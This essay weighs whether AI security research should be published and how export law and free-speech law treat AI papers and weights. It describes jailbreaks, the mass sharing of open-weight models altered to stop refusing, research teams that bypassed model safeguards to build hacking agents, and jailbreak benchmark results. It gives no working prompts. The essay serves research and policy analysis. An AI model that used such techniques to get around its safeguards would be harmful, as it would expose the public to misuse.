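In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose judging whether publishing research will increase or reduce misuse by asking how much it adds to what attackers and defenders could already do.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they can't apply it, or if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from one another. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others supply one piece of a project that also takes money and expertise. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves.

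What researchers release affects who benefits. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

The same questions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and a way to distribute it. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system.

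Shevlane and Dafoe exclude an argument researchers often make, that a risky paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same result. Because every group could argue this, Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their test also leaves out the benefits of open science unrelated to security, so a paper could fail it and still be worth publishing.

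### Why software is an unreliable guide

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both sides used arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice in software of telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Two students at Brown University copied the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before making a flaw public.

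The custom suits software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers often install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that, for 97.1% of 26,803 flaws with a public fix on the code-sharing site GitHub, programmers had written the fix before the flaw's official disclosure, typically 18 days before.

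Even software can fall short of this ideal. *Aftershock* (2026) found that fixes to Linux, the system underneath Android, took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, though this figure comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

AI misuse is often harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix. Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

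Jailbreaks resemble software flaws more than the faked voice does, because they exploit a weakness in a technical system that someone may be able to change. How far the comparison holds depends on who controls the model.

### A hosted model and an open-weight model

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on two equally capable models. One runs only on its developer's servers, and anyone can download the other.

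| Question | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the flaw anyway? | Often, if it is simple | Often, and they can study the weights too |
| Can they use it? | Until the developer blocks it or closes their accounts | For as long as they keep a copy |
| Can the developer fix it? | Usually in part | Only in later versions |
| Does the fix spread? | To all users at once | Only to people who switch versions |

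Developers can add safeguards to a hosted model after a weakness is reported, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier after the report behind the June 2026 letter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough against the core safeguards of frontier models. Google has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such a model, and the same report describes hackers using false pretexts to get help from Gemini.

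A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (2026) stresses how hard it is to coordinate a response when one flaw affects many providers. If a researcher publishes as soon as the first company has a fix, the other companies' customers are still exposed.

Attackers may not need a jailbreak for open-weight models, because they can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing, then share the altered version. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, often in formats that run on a home computer. One account behind 936 of these copies has since disappeared from the site, but about a thousand other accounts also made copies.

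The timing of this growth suggests that tools matter more than papers. 10a Labs cites academic work going back to 2023 for the main techniques. For 22 months, people produced about 89 altered models a month. Then, in November 2025, someone released a program that could alter a model with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups making them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. The program accounts for only part of the increase, because it produced only slightly more than half of the new models.

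More altered models don't necessarily mean more harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a broader search, counted 11,598 altered models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so most of the demand was for a small number of models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on altered models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. These applications began to multiply in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install and run. The one-command program came out after that.

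### Has anyone measured the uplift?

Measuring misuse uplift from a published jailbreak requires comparing what people can do with it to what they can do with a search engine or an older model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely include this comparison. Most document harmful output without assessing whether anyone could use it. Anthropic's tests of older models after the June shutdown were an exception.

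Google's reports on hackers give a rough idea of how attackers use public work. According to Computer Weekly, by early 2025 Google had seen a "handful" of cases in which hackers made low-effort attempts to use publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini. Fortune (2025) describes one group that tried several of these jailbreaks to get Python code from Gemini.

By May 2026 the hackers were more ambitious. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a group with suspected links to China that used ready-made AI security-testing agents against a Japanese technology company. Other hackers experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 old software flaws, which can help a model look for new ones.

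Attackers use public security work, including working tools and large datasets. How much they gain from it is unclear, because Google does not say what they could have done without it and can report only the activity it detects.

### What researchers release

Few attack papers report doing much to protect the public. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. These papers pose a problem similar to that of jailbreak papers, because anyone who obtains such an agent can aim it at a new target.

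| What the researchers did with the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Released the source code | 21 (39%) |
| Published prompts but not the full code | 6 (11%) |
| Withheld it or limited access, citing security | 4 (7%) |
| Did not mention availability | 23 (43%) |

Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that people could misuse the work, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete protective step. They counted reporting a flaw or jailbreak to the company concerned, restricting access, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers as protective steps. 91% of the papers described precautions for the experiment itself, such as isolating the test machines. Nine of the research teams had bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer.

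Researchers released code or prompts with 68% of the 19 preprints (papers posted without peer review) and 40% of the 35 reviewed papers. These samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The preprints were also about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics, so the figures don't show that reviewed work is more responsible.

Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have warned companies privately. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 ethics rules at six security conferences. All six can now reject a paper that breaks the rules, but only USENIX Security requires every paper to describe its protective measures or list the risks that remain.

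Jailbreak researchers have similar habits. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Twenty-seven had public code, but only 6% included any ethical guidance. Some included harmful answers produced by jailbreaks, with no warning or limit on access, and the paper calls these "unguarded attack resources". The 6% figure somewhat overstates the problem, since 13 of the benchmarks tested whether models make things up, a less dangerous subject.

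### How one benchmark decides

MLCommons, a consortium that runs widely used AI tests, has measured how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave the models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for requests about weapons of mass harm.

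In deciding what to release about a weakness, they consider how severe it is, whether it works on other models, how easily people could exploit it on a large scale, whether anyone can patch it, and what might follow from its use. They also ask whether a release would merely document the weakness or make it materially easier to exploit. For each category of harmful content, they consider:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be;
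- whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the content has any lawful purpose;
- whether attackers mainly lack information, or materials and equipment;
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

They judge each release by its worst realistic harm, not the most likely one, and assume they can never take a release back. They published each model's overall result, but gave results for each kind of harm and each type of attack only as averages across all the models. They withheld the prompts, the attack code and the names of the jailbreaks, but approved auditors and researchers can see all of these under controlled conditions.

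The factors can conflict. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish weapons results in more detail than averages, because a lack of specialist knowledge limits attackers most. For child sexual exploitation material, MLCommons plans to release results for each model once it can attach margins of error, because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. It plans to do so even though the material has no lawful purpose, which might seem a reason for equal secrecy.

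Withholding the prompts may protect the test more than it protects the public. All the jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of them. But a developer with the exact prompts could train a model to pass the test without making it safer in general. Maple and colleagues cite protecting the public and protecting the test as reasons for withholding the prompts.

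### The case for publishing

Publication can get flaws repaired, because developers learn what is wrong and have a public reason to act. Developers can also learn about flaws from a private report, which doesn't alert attackers. But a private report reaches only the companies that the researcher thinks to contact, and the nine teams that bypassed safeguards apparently contacted nobody. For hosted models, this is a good reason to delay publication until the affected developers have had time to respond, but not to withhold the results permanently.

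Outsiders also need published results to check developers' claims. A company that tests only plain requests can truthfully say that its model almost always refuses to help with weapons. The MLCommons averages show how misleading that claim could be, and they don't reveal any attack. But averages require readers to trust the tester. The benchmark's automated judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe, so Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. Without the prompts and answers, an outside scientist can't tell which results are wrong.

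Publication may also lead to better defences, though the record is mixed. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack they can think of, whereas an attack has to work only once, often under favourable conditions.

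Zhang still considers attack research essential. The count probably misses a lot of defensive work, because companies tend to keep their protections private. Some published attacks would also be less useful to a criminal than they look, because the test conditions were favourable.

### The case against publishing

The most serious objection to publishing is that developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already saved. A jailbreak that works on those copies today will still work in five years, when more people may know how to exploit it. Developers can use the published results to make their next model safer.

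A published jailbreak adds little once people can download a copy of the same model that no longer refuses anything. This is often the case for popular models, which have many altered copies. The argument is a weaker defence of research on how to remove safeguards, because the same technique may work on models that nobody has altered yet. Developers can still learn from those papers, before releasing any weights, that their safeguards may not last.

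Publication can also reduce the skill an attacker needs. The clearest evidence is the surge in altered models, but that surge followed the one-command program, long after the first papers. Researchers can describe a weakness and report how often an attack succeeds without releasing a program that carries it out. Withholding the program makes it harder for other scientists to check the result, a conflict that Happe and Cito also acknowledge. It also makes the program subject to the EAR.

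## Does openness separate safe research from dangerous research?

Under the EAR, a researcher needs no licence to post an attack program online but might need one to show it only to a trusted colleague abroad. Openness does not make research harmless, and the exclusion's creators never thought it did. The Corson panel argued that open research does more good than harm overall. That argument depends on four premises, some of which hold better for AI than others.

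### The case for the present line

Published knowledge cannot be recalled, so requiring a licence for a paper that anyone in Beijing can already download would burden Americans without keeping it from anyone. This is as true of AI as of physics, but it justifies exempting only what is already public. The exclusion also covers a draft that nobody outside the laboratory has seen, if the researchers are free to publish it and intend to. Because publication cannot be undone, there is if anything a reason to review such a draft carefully first. Under European export law, by contrast, an intention to publish controlled technology does not exempt it, and releasing it without permission could break the law, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021).

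The next premise is that science advances fastest where people practise it openly. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, used this premise to argue against controls on general AI software. American companies gave away their programming libraries because outsiders improved them for free and new employees already knew how to use them. Controls would also have made American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers, when immigrants held more than half of Silicon Valley's technology jobs.

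Much of that still seems right, especially about people. But Flynn assumed that each finished AI system could do only one narrow task, so the government could control the dangerous applications and leave the general tools alone. A modern language model is both a general tool and a finished application. The companies with the strongest models now reveal little about how they build them, and secrecy has not obviously slowed them down. "Security by accomplishment" also works only if the country that publishes stays ahead of those who read its research. ByteDance and Tsinghua improved on DeepSeek's published training method within about two months. The premise is a decent argument for keeping a whole field open, but it is much weaker as an argument for publishing any particular method.

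Openness also lets outsiders check safety claims. This premise fits AI best, because companies have an interest in calling their own models safe, and the MLCommons results showed how much a test with plain requests can miss. However, the exclusion does not require anyone to release what a checker would need. A paper on how safe a company's model is remains exempt even if the company keeps the model and the test prompts private.

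Another premise is that officials are poor judges of which findings matter, and its best-known test came from biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), an American advisory board recommended that December that journals leave out crucial details. The board reversed itself the following March, after a closer look and some clarifications from the researchers. American officials changed course faster over Fable 5 in 2026, restricting it three days after its release and lifting the controls 18 days later.

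One could read such reversals as a sign that officials learn. They still suggest that a first official judgement isn't worth much.

Researchers also struggle to predict what their findings will lead to. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped to develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier's team was surprised by its own success. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for that code. Similarly, the Anthropic researchers who described induction heads had no way of knowing that their explanation would help someone design H3. If nobody can reliably make such predictions, the openness test has an advantage because it doesn't require them. To apply it, a university mostly has to read its contracts and ask its researchers what they plan to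 publish.

### The penalty on caution

The main objection is that the test favors publication even in the cases where publication is most dangerous. Suppose a team discovers how to train equally capable models with half the computing power, and worries about who will use the method. If the team posts the complete recipe, the recipe is not subject to the EAR. If the team instead shares it in confidence with five trusted laboratories, two of them outside the United States, the recipe is subject to the EAR, and sending it to those two is an export.

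| | Published in full | Withheld, or shared in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High uplift:** a recipe that halves the cost of training | Outside the EAR, and anyone can use it | Subject to the EAR, and BIS could require a licence by letter |
| **Low uplift:** a way to spot when a model is flattering its user | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR, though a licence is rarely necessary |

The uplift that research provides does not affect whether export law covers it. The researcher's legal exposure depends only on whether the results are shared openly, and it is greater when the researcher withholds them out of caution.

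Researchers can take some precautions without losing the exclusion. A team that reports a jailbreak to the developer and waits three months for a fix before publishing keeps the exclusion, because it was free to publish and intended to throughout. Under BIS's rule, researchers can also voluntarily submit a paper for government review and keep the exclusion, provided they respect the outcome.

Research material loses the exclusion if researchers decide to withhold it permanently, if recipients promise not to share it, or if access to it is controlled. The European Commission draws a useful distinction about access, although it was interpreting European law. It treats individual approval of each applicant as a restriction, but not a registration form that anyone may complete. By that test, MLCommons restricts access to its jailbreak prompts, because researchers must be approved to see them.

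The best reply is that this hardly matters, because most AI methods are not on the control list and withheld work therefore usually needs no licence. The team with the cheap training recipe could send it in confidence to a laboratory in London without breaking any rule. On this view, being "subject to the EAR" has few consequences, and few researchers probably consider the EAR when deciding what to publish.

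That reply is correct for most AI research today. It fails in cases that may already need a licence, such as a finding about pathogens or a recipient on the Entity List. It also fails if BIS sends the owner an is-informed letter or adds AI methods to the control list. The last two cases are the most troubling, because BIS would presumably choose the methods with the most uplift. The reply therefore works for low-uplift research, where caution has little value, but is least dependable for the findings that a responsible laboratory would most want to share with only a few people. A laboratory also can't rely on the reply when it plans its research, because an is-informed letter takes effect at once.

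A better defence of the rule is that if BIS exempted everything researchers withheld out of caution, any company could call its trade secrets too dangerous to publish and send them wherever it liked. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a cautious laboratory from a secretive one. This is a good reason not to exempt all withheld work, but it isn't a reason to treat sharing a jailbreak with a vetted safety institute in an allied country the same way as selling it.

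### Laboratories that publish some of their work

Most large AI companies publish some findings and keep others private. BIS judges the intent to publish separately for each finding, so a paper can be exempt while a table left out of it is not.

A professor's finding is normally outside the EAR from the start, but a finding at a company with a publication committee is subject to the EAR until the committee clears it. If a professor and a company researcher made the same discovery, only the professor could immediately discuss it with a foreign colleague without considering export law.

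A company could change this by giving up its veto over publication. If its interpretability researchers could publish whatever they liked, their findings would be exempt from the start, and a researcher who later held one back would bring only that finding under the EAR. BIS could not use a letter to restrict the rest. Few companies will want to do this for training methods, which are worth a great deal of money, but they might lose little by doing it for safety research. However, the company could no longer stop an employee from publishing something dangerous.

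The exclusion also covers only the kind of research that scientists ordinarily publish. Work on language models clearly qualified in 2018, but large-scale training may no longer qualify if the leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret. The rule doesn't specify whether to consider the practice of the whole field, one speciality or a single laboratory. A university group that publishes everything is probably safe on any reading, but a company that publishes one training paper in ten has a weaker claim for its unpublished drafts, even those it has cleared for publication. Once a paper is on a public website, this doubt no longer matters because a separate rule covers published information.

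### Other places to draw the line

Other rules depend on the purpose of the research, its content or the act of releasing it. Three example papers help to compare these rules. An interpretability paper explains how a model detects that it is being tested. A red-team report describes a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but leaves out the exact prompts. A training-method paper gives a full recipe for halving the cost of training and is released with a large general-purpose model.

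| Test | Interpretability paper | Red-team report | Training-method paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (the EAR) | Exempt | Exempt, except for the withheld prompts | Exempt |
| Purpose (Wassenaar, the EU and the UK) | Probably counts as basic research | Does not count | Does not count |
| Content (US biology policy, adapted to AI) | Allowed | Depends on the harm | Depends on whether capability uplift counts as a danger |
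| Release (the EU AI Act) | Not covered | Not covered | The paper is not covered, but the model may be |

### Purpose

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other countries coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, exempts "basic scientific research". The EU copies this exemption into its own control list. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines such research as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Global Affairs Canada's rules contain the same exemption.

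To distinguish basic research from other research, officials use a scale that NASA invented for space technology, which runs from 1, for the most basic principles, to 9, for a proven system. The European Commission generally accepts levels 1 and 2 as basic, considers levels 3 and 4 case by case, and rejects anything higher. It also treats industry funding as a sign that research may not be basic. In the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, levels 1 to 3 are likely to qualify, but the research must aim "solely" at new knowledge. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* adds that the work should have no links to industry and no collaborator who sets conditions on publication.

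The dispute over Fouchier's H5N1 study shows how this test applies to a real paper. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to publish. He called the study basic research but also said it would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest, got the licence in April 2012, and published in *Science* that June. His employer sued over the principle. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, as CIDRAP reported. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence and there was nothing left to sue over, so whether the research was basic was never settled.

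For AI, the purpose test has a perverse result. Alignment research has a practical aim, which is to make systems behave as people intend. The interpretability paper probably qualifies if its aim is only to understand the model, but it may stop qualifying if the researchers say they hope to fix the model. Red-teaming a named product would almost never qualify. The research on induction heads would have passed easily, although it later helped people design a new architecture. The test also gives researchers a reason to play down to export officials the usefulness that funders want to hear about.

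The consequences today are small, because the exemption only matters for technology on the control list. The EU list has no category for AI, so most AI papers need no licence in Europe whatever their purpose.

The British rules also differ from the American ones in how they treat people and drafts. The UK has no deemed exports, so a professor in Manchester can discuss controlled technology with a Chinese student in the laboratory without an export licence, though the student may have needed separate clearance to study the subject. But the professor needs a licence to send a controlled manuscript to a reviewer in Boston, because the manuscript is not yet public. An American professor with the same unpublished results could do both without a licence if the results were fundamental research.

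### Content

In biology, the U.S. government tries to judge whether the research itself is hazardous. In July, the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists several, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, but the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research, as Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains.

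Scientists must keep checking their projects against these definitions, and a government board reviews doubtful proposals before an agency funds them. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It covers only federally supported work, but officials will consider measures for private research.

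This is the only one of the four tests directly based on danger, and the early reaction shows how hard danger is to judge. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the broad categories would impede work on infectious diseases. Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)). The government was also more hesitant about AI than about viruses, choosing to have a group of agencies monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban funding for it (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

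An AI version would need its own list of dangerous outcomes. Misuse uplift seems manageable, since a board could approve a jailbreak that produces rude jokes and block one that produces working instructions for a nerve agent, much as MLCommons already decides what to release. Capability uplift is far harder. If the list included "makes models much cheaper to train", it would cover a large share of good machine-learning research, along with InstructGPT and DeepSeek's R1. Without that entry, the board would approve the kind of paper with the largest measured effect on what models can do.

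The biology policy's method of enforcement would not carry over well to AI either. The policy works by refusing funding before an experiment starts, but private companies pay for most research on the strongest models. An AI board would therefore have to restrict private research or publications directly, and the Constitution may limit its power to do so.

### Release

Publication takes research out of the American export regulations, but it may bring research under the EU's AI Act, a law on the safety of AI products. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as development work before a product reaches the market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that uploading a model to a public site could count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The researchers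 would then have the duties of a commercial provider. For a system in a high-risk area such as hiring or policing, these duties include managing its risks and keeping technical documentation throughout its life, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million.

The argument is plausible but not certain, because the Act only covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts a model once, for other scientists, doesn't look very commercial. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies, so courts should read "commercial" broadly. They admit that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. Their more realistic worry is that cautious legal departments will stop researchers from releasing models even when the law would have allowed it. An open-source licence helps only partly, because the Act's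 open-source exemption leaves out high-risk systems and does not fully cover general-purpose models.

This test exempts all three papers and focuses on things that people can run. That fits the evidence on misuse fairly well, since the number of altered open-weight models jumped after someone released a convenient program, long after the academic papers were published. But the Act regulates AI systems and models, and a script that strips the safeguards from somebody else's model is probably neither. Exempting the training-method paper is also a weakness, because a competitor who knows the method may not need the model.

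## Could the government lawfully restrict AI publications?

A board with the power to block dangerous AI papers would have to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Judging by past cases, the government would probably lose in court if it tried to block an ordinary research paper, but might win if the publication gave working instructions for a weapon. It is harder to predict how courts would treat model weights, because none of the leading cases concerned them.

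### Why courts distrust bans before publication

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement that applies to speech before publication. American courts treat it as worse than punishment after publication and presume it is unconstitutional. People who need an official's approval may censor themselves, and officials can easily hide abuses of this power because the public never sees what they suppressed.

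In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left the government a narrow power to block publication of information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. The government tried to use this exception in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before a court could block it. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lower courts and lawyers generally use his words as the test.

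A licensing scheme with safeguards is more likely to be upheld than an outright ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed time, that a court review the decision promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. Judges disagree about whether the last requirement applies to every licensing scheme.

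### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed an export licence for the source code, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995. The following year the Commerce Department took over, with rules that denied encryption software the exemptions for published software and fundamental research.

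In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once an application went to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The panel therefore held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It also rejected the idea that export rules matter less because they only affect foreigners, since the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak.

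No court has to follow that opinion, though lawyers still cite the panel's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in a September 1999 order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened because the government loosened its rules first. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

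Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but said he would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

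But Junger did not get the export rules struck down. The judges said national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the newly loosened rules. They described a test called intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier for the government to meet than Stewart's. The government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly reduce that harm.

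### The firearm files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2018, after the company settled a dispute with the federal government, New Jersey banned giving such files to anyone in the state except registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, and *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts the eight years of litigation that followed.

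Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but not code that is purely functional and has no expressive purpose or use. They said courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates.

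The Third Circuit never decided whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint said too little about the files for the court to apply the test, and the company had turned down a chance to add more. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun-control group, described the result as a victory for regulation, while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

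Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only when the code shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). As of early December, the court had not said whether it would hear the case.

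### The hydrogen-bomb article

The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a trial court decision from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all of it came from public sources. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that public facts can become dangerous when combined.

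Judge Robert Warren blocked the technical parts of the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, though he did not think a reader could build one in a basement. He also found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk", because a court can later correct a mistake about free speech but nobody can undo a nuclear war.

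The order did not keep the secret for long. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper published a separate letter revealing the secret, the government abandoned its case, an appeals court cancelled Warren's order, and the magazine printed the article that November.

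No higher court approved Warren's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it. But the ruling shows that a judge may find that speeding up a foreign country's progress is a serious enough harm to justify restricting publication, at least when that progress is toward a hydrogen bomb.

### Two ways to make private research secret

Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain information even if the government had no part in producing it. "Restricted data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of such material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government does not have to show that anyone had previously classified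 the information or leaked it.

The Act would cover an AI paper only if the paper contained nuclear data, such as a model's detailed answer about warhead design. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would struggle to define what the law covered. Data on how to build an atomic bomb has few other uses, whereas a better training method could improve a medical assistant, a hacking tool or both. Nuclear weapons research also took place mostly inside government programmes, while AI researchers have published their basic methods for decades.

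The other route is a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application. If they think disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if it was privately funded. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and go to prison, and one who obeys can claim compensation.

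This system depends on the inventor applying for a patent. AI researchers usually post a paper without applying for one, and by the time an agency hears of the method, anyone may have downloaded the paper. American law also does not allow patents on abstract mathematical ideas, so some AI methods cannot be patented.

### Mark and Scher's proposal

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether Congress could restrict AI research as it did nuclear research. They work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the scheme they analyse, agencies could classify AI research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for publishing other secrets. They also consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.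 They call both policies sound but do not urge lawmakers to prioritise them.

Their analysis has four main conclusions:

- **Algorithms are probably protected speech.** Engineers write, read and discuss the code that trains and runs models, and universities teach many of the same techniques.
- **Weights probably are not.** Nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare them to object code.
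- **Classifying research would be a classic prior restraint.** A secrecy label would not be enough, since the Pentagon Papers already had one. The government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and AI had not yet produced evidence comparable to that for nuclear weapons.
- **The power would have to come from Congress.** In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance.

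They think requiring approval for model releases would be easier to defend than classification. If the rules had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, judges might accept them even if models count as speech.

### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher's argument about weights relies partly on a misreading. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the panel expressed "no opinion" on it because Snuffle did not involve any. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs, another appeals court treated even object code as speech when one programmer shares it with another.

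By that reasoning, a researcher who releases weights so that others can study what a model has learned is communicating with those people. Interpretability tools strengthen the argument because they let people understand some of what the weights represent. But the Third Circuit also compared some code to an aeronautical chart, which pilots use as they would a compass. That comparison fits weights that people download only to run a chatbot. The same file could therefore count as speech when a laboratory shares it for study but only as a tool when a company distributes it to customers.

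Winning this argument might not help a developer much. The court in *Corley* still upheld the ban on distributing the DVD software, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A ban on releasing dangerous weights could survive for the same reason, even if a ban on a paper describing them would not.

### Are detailed instructions different?

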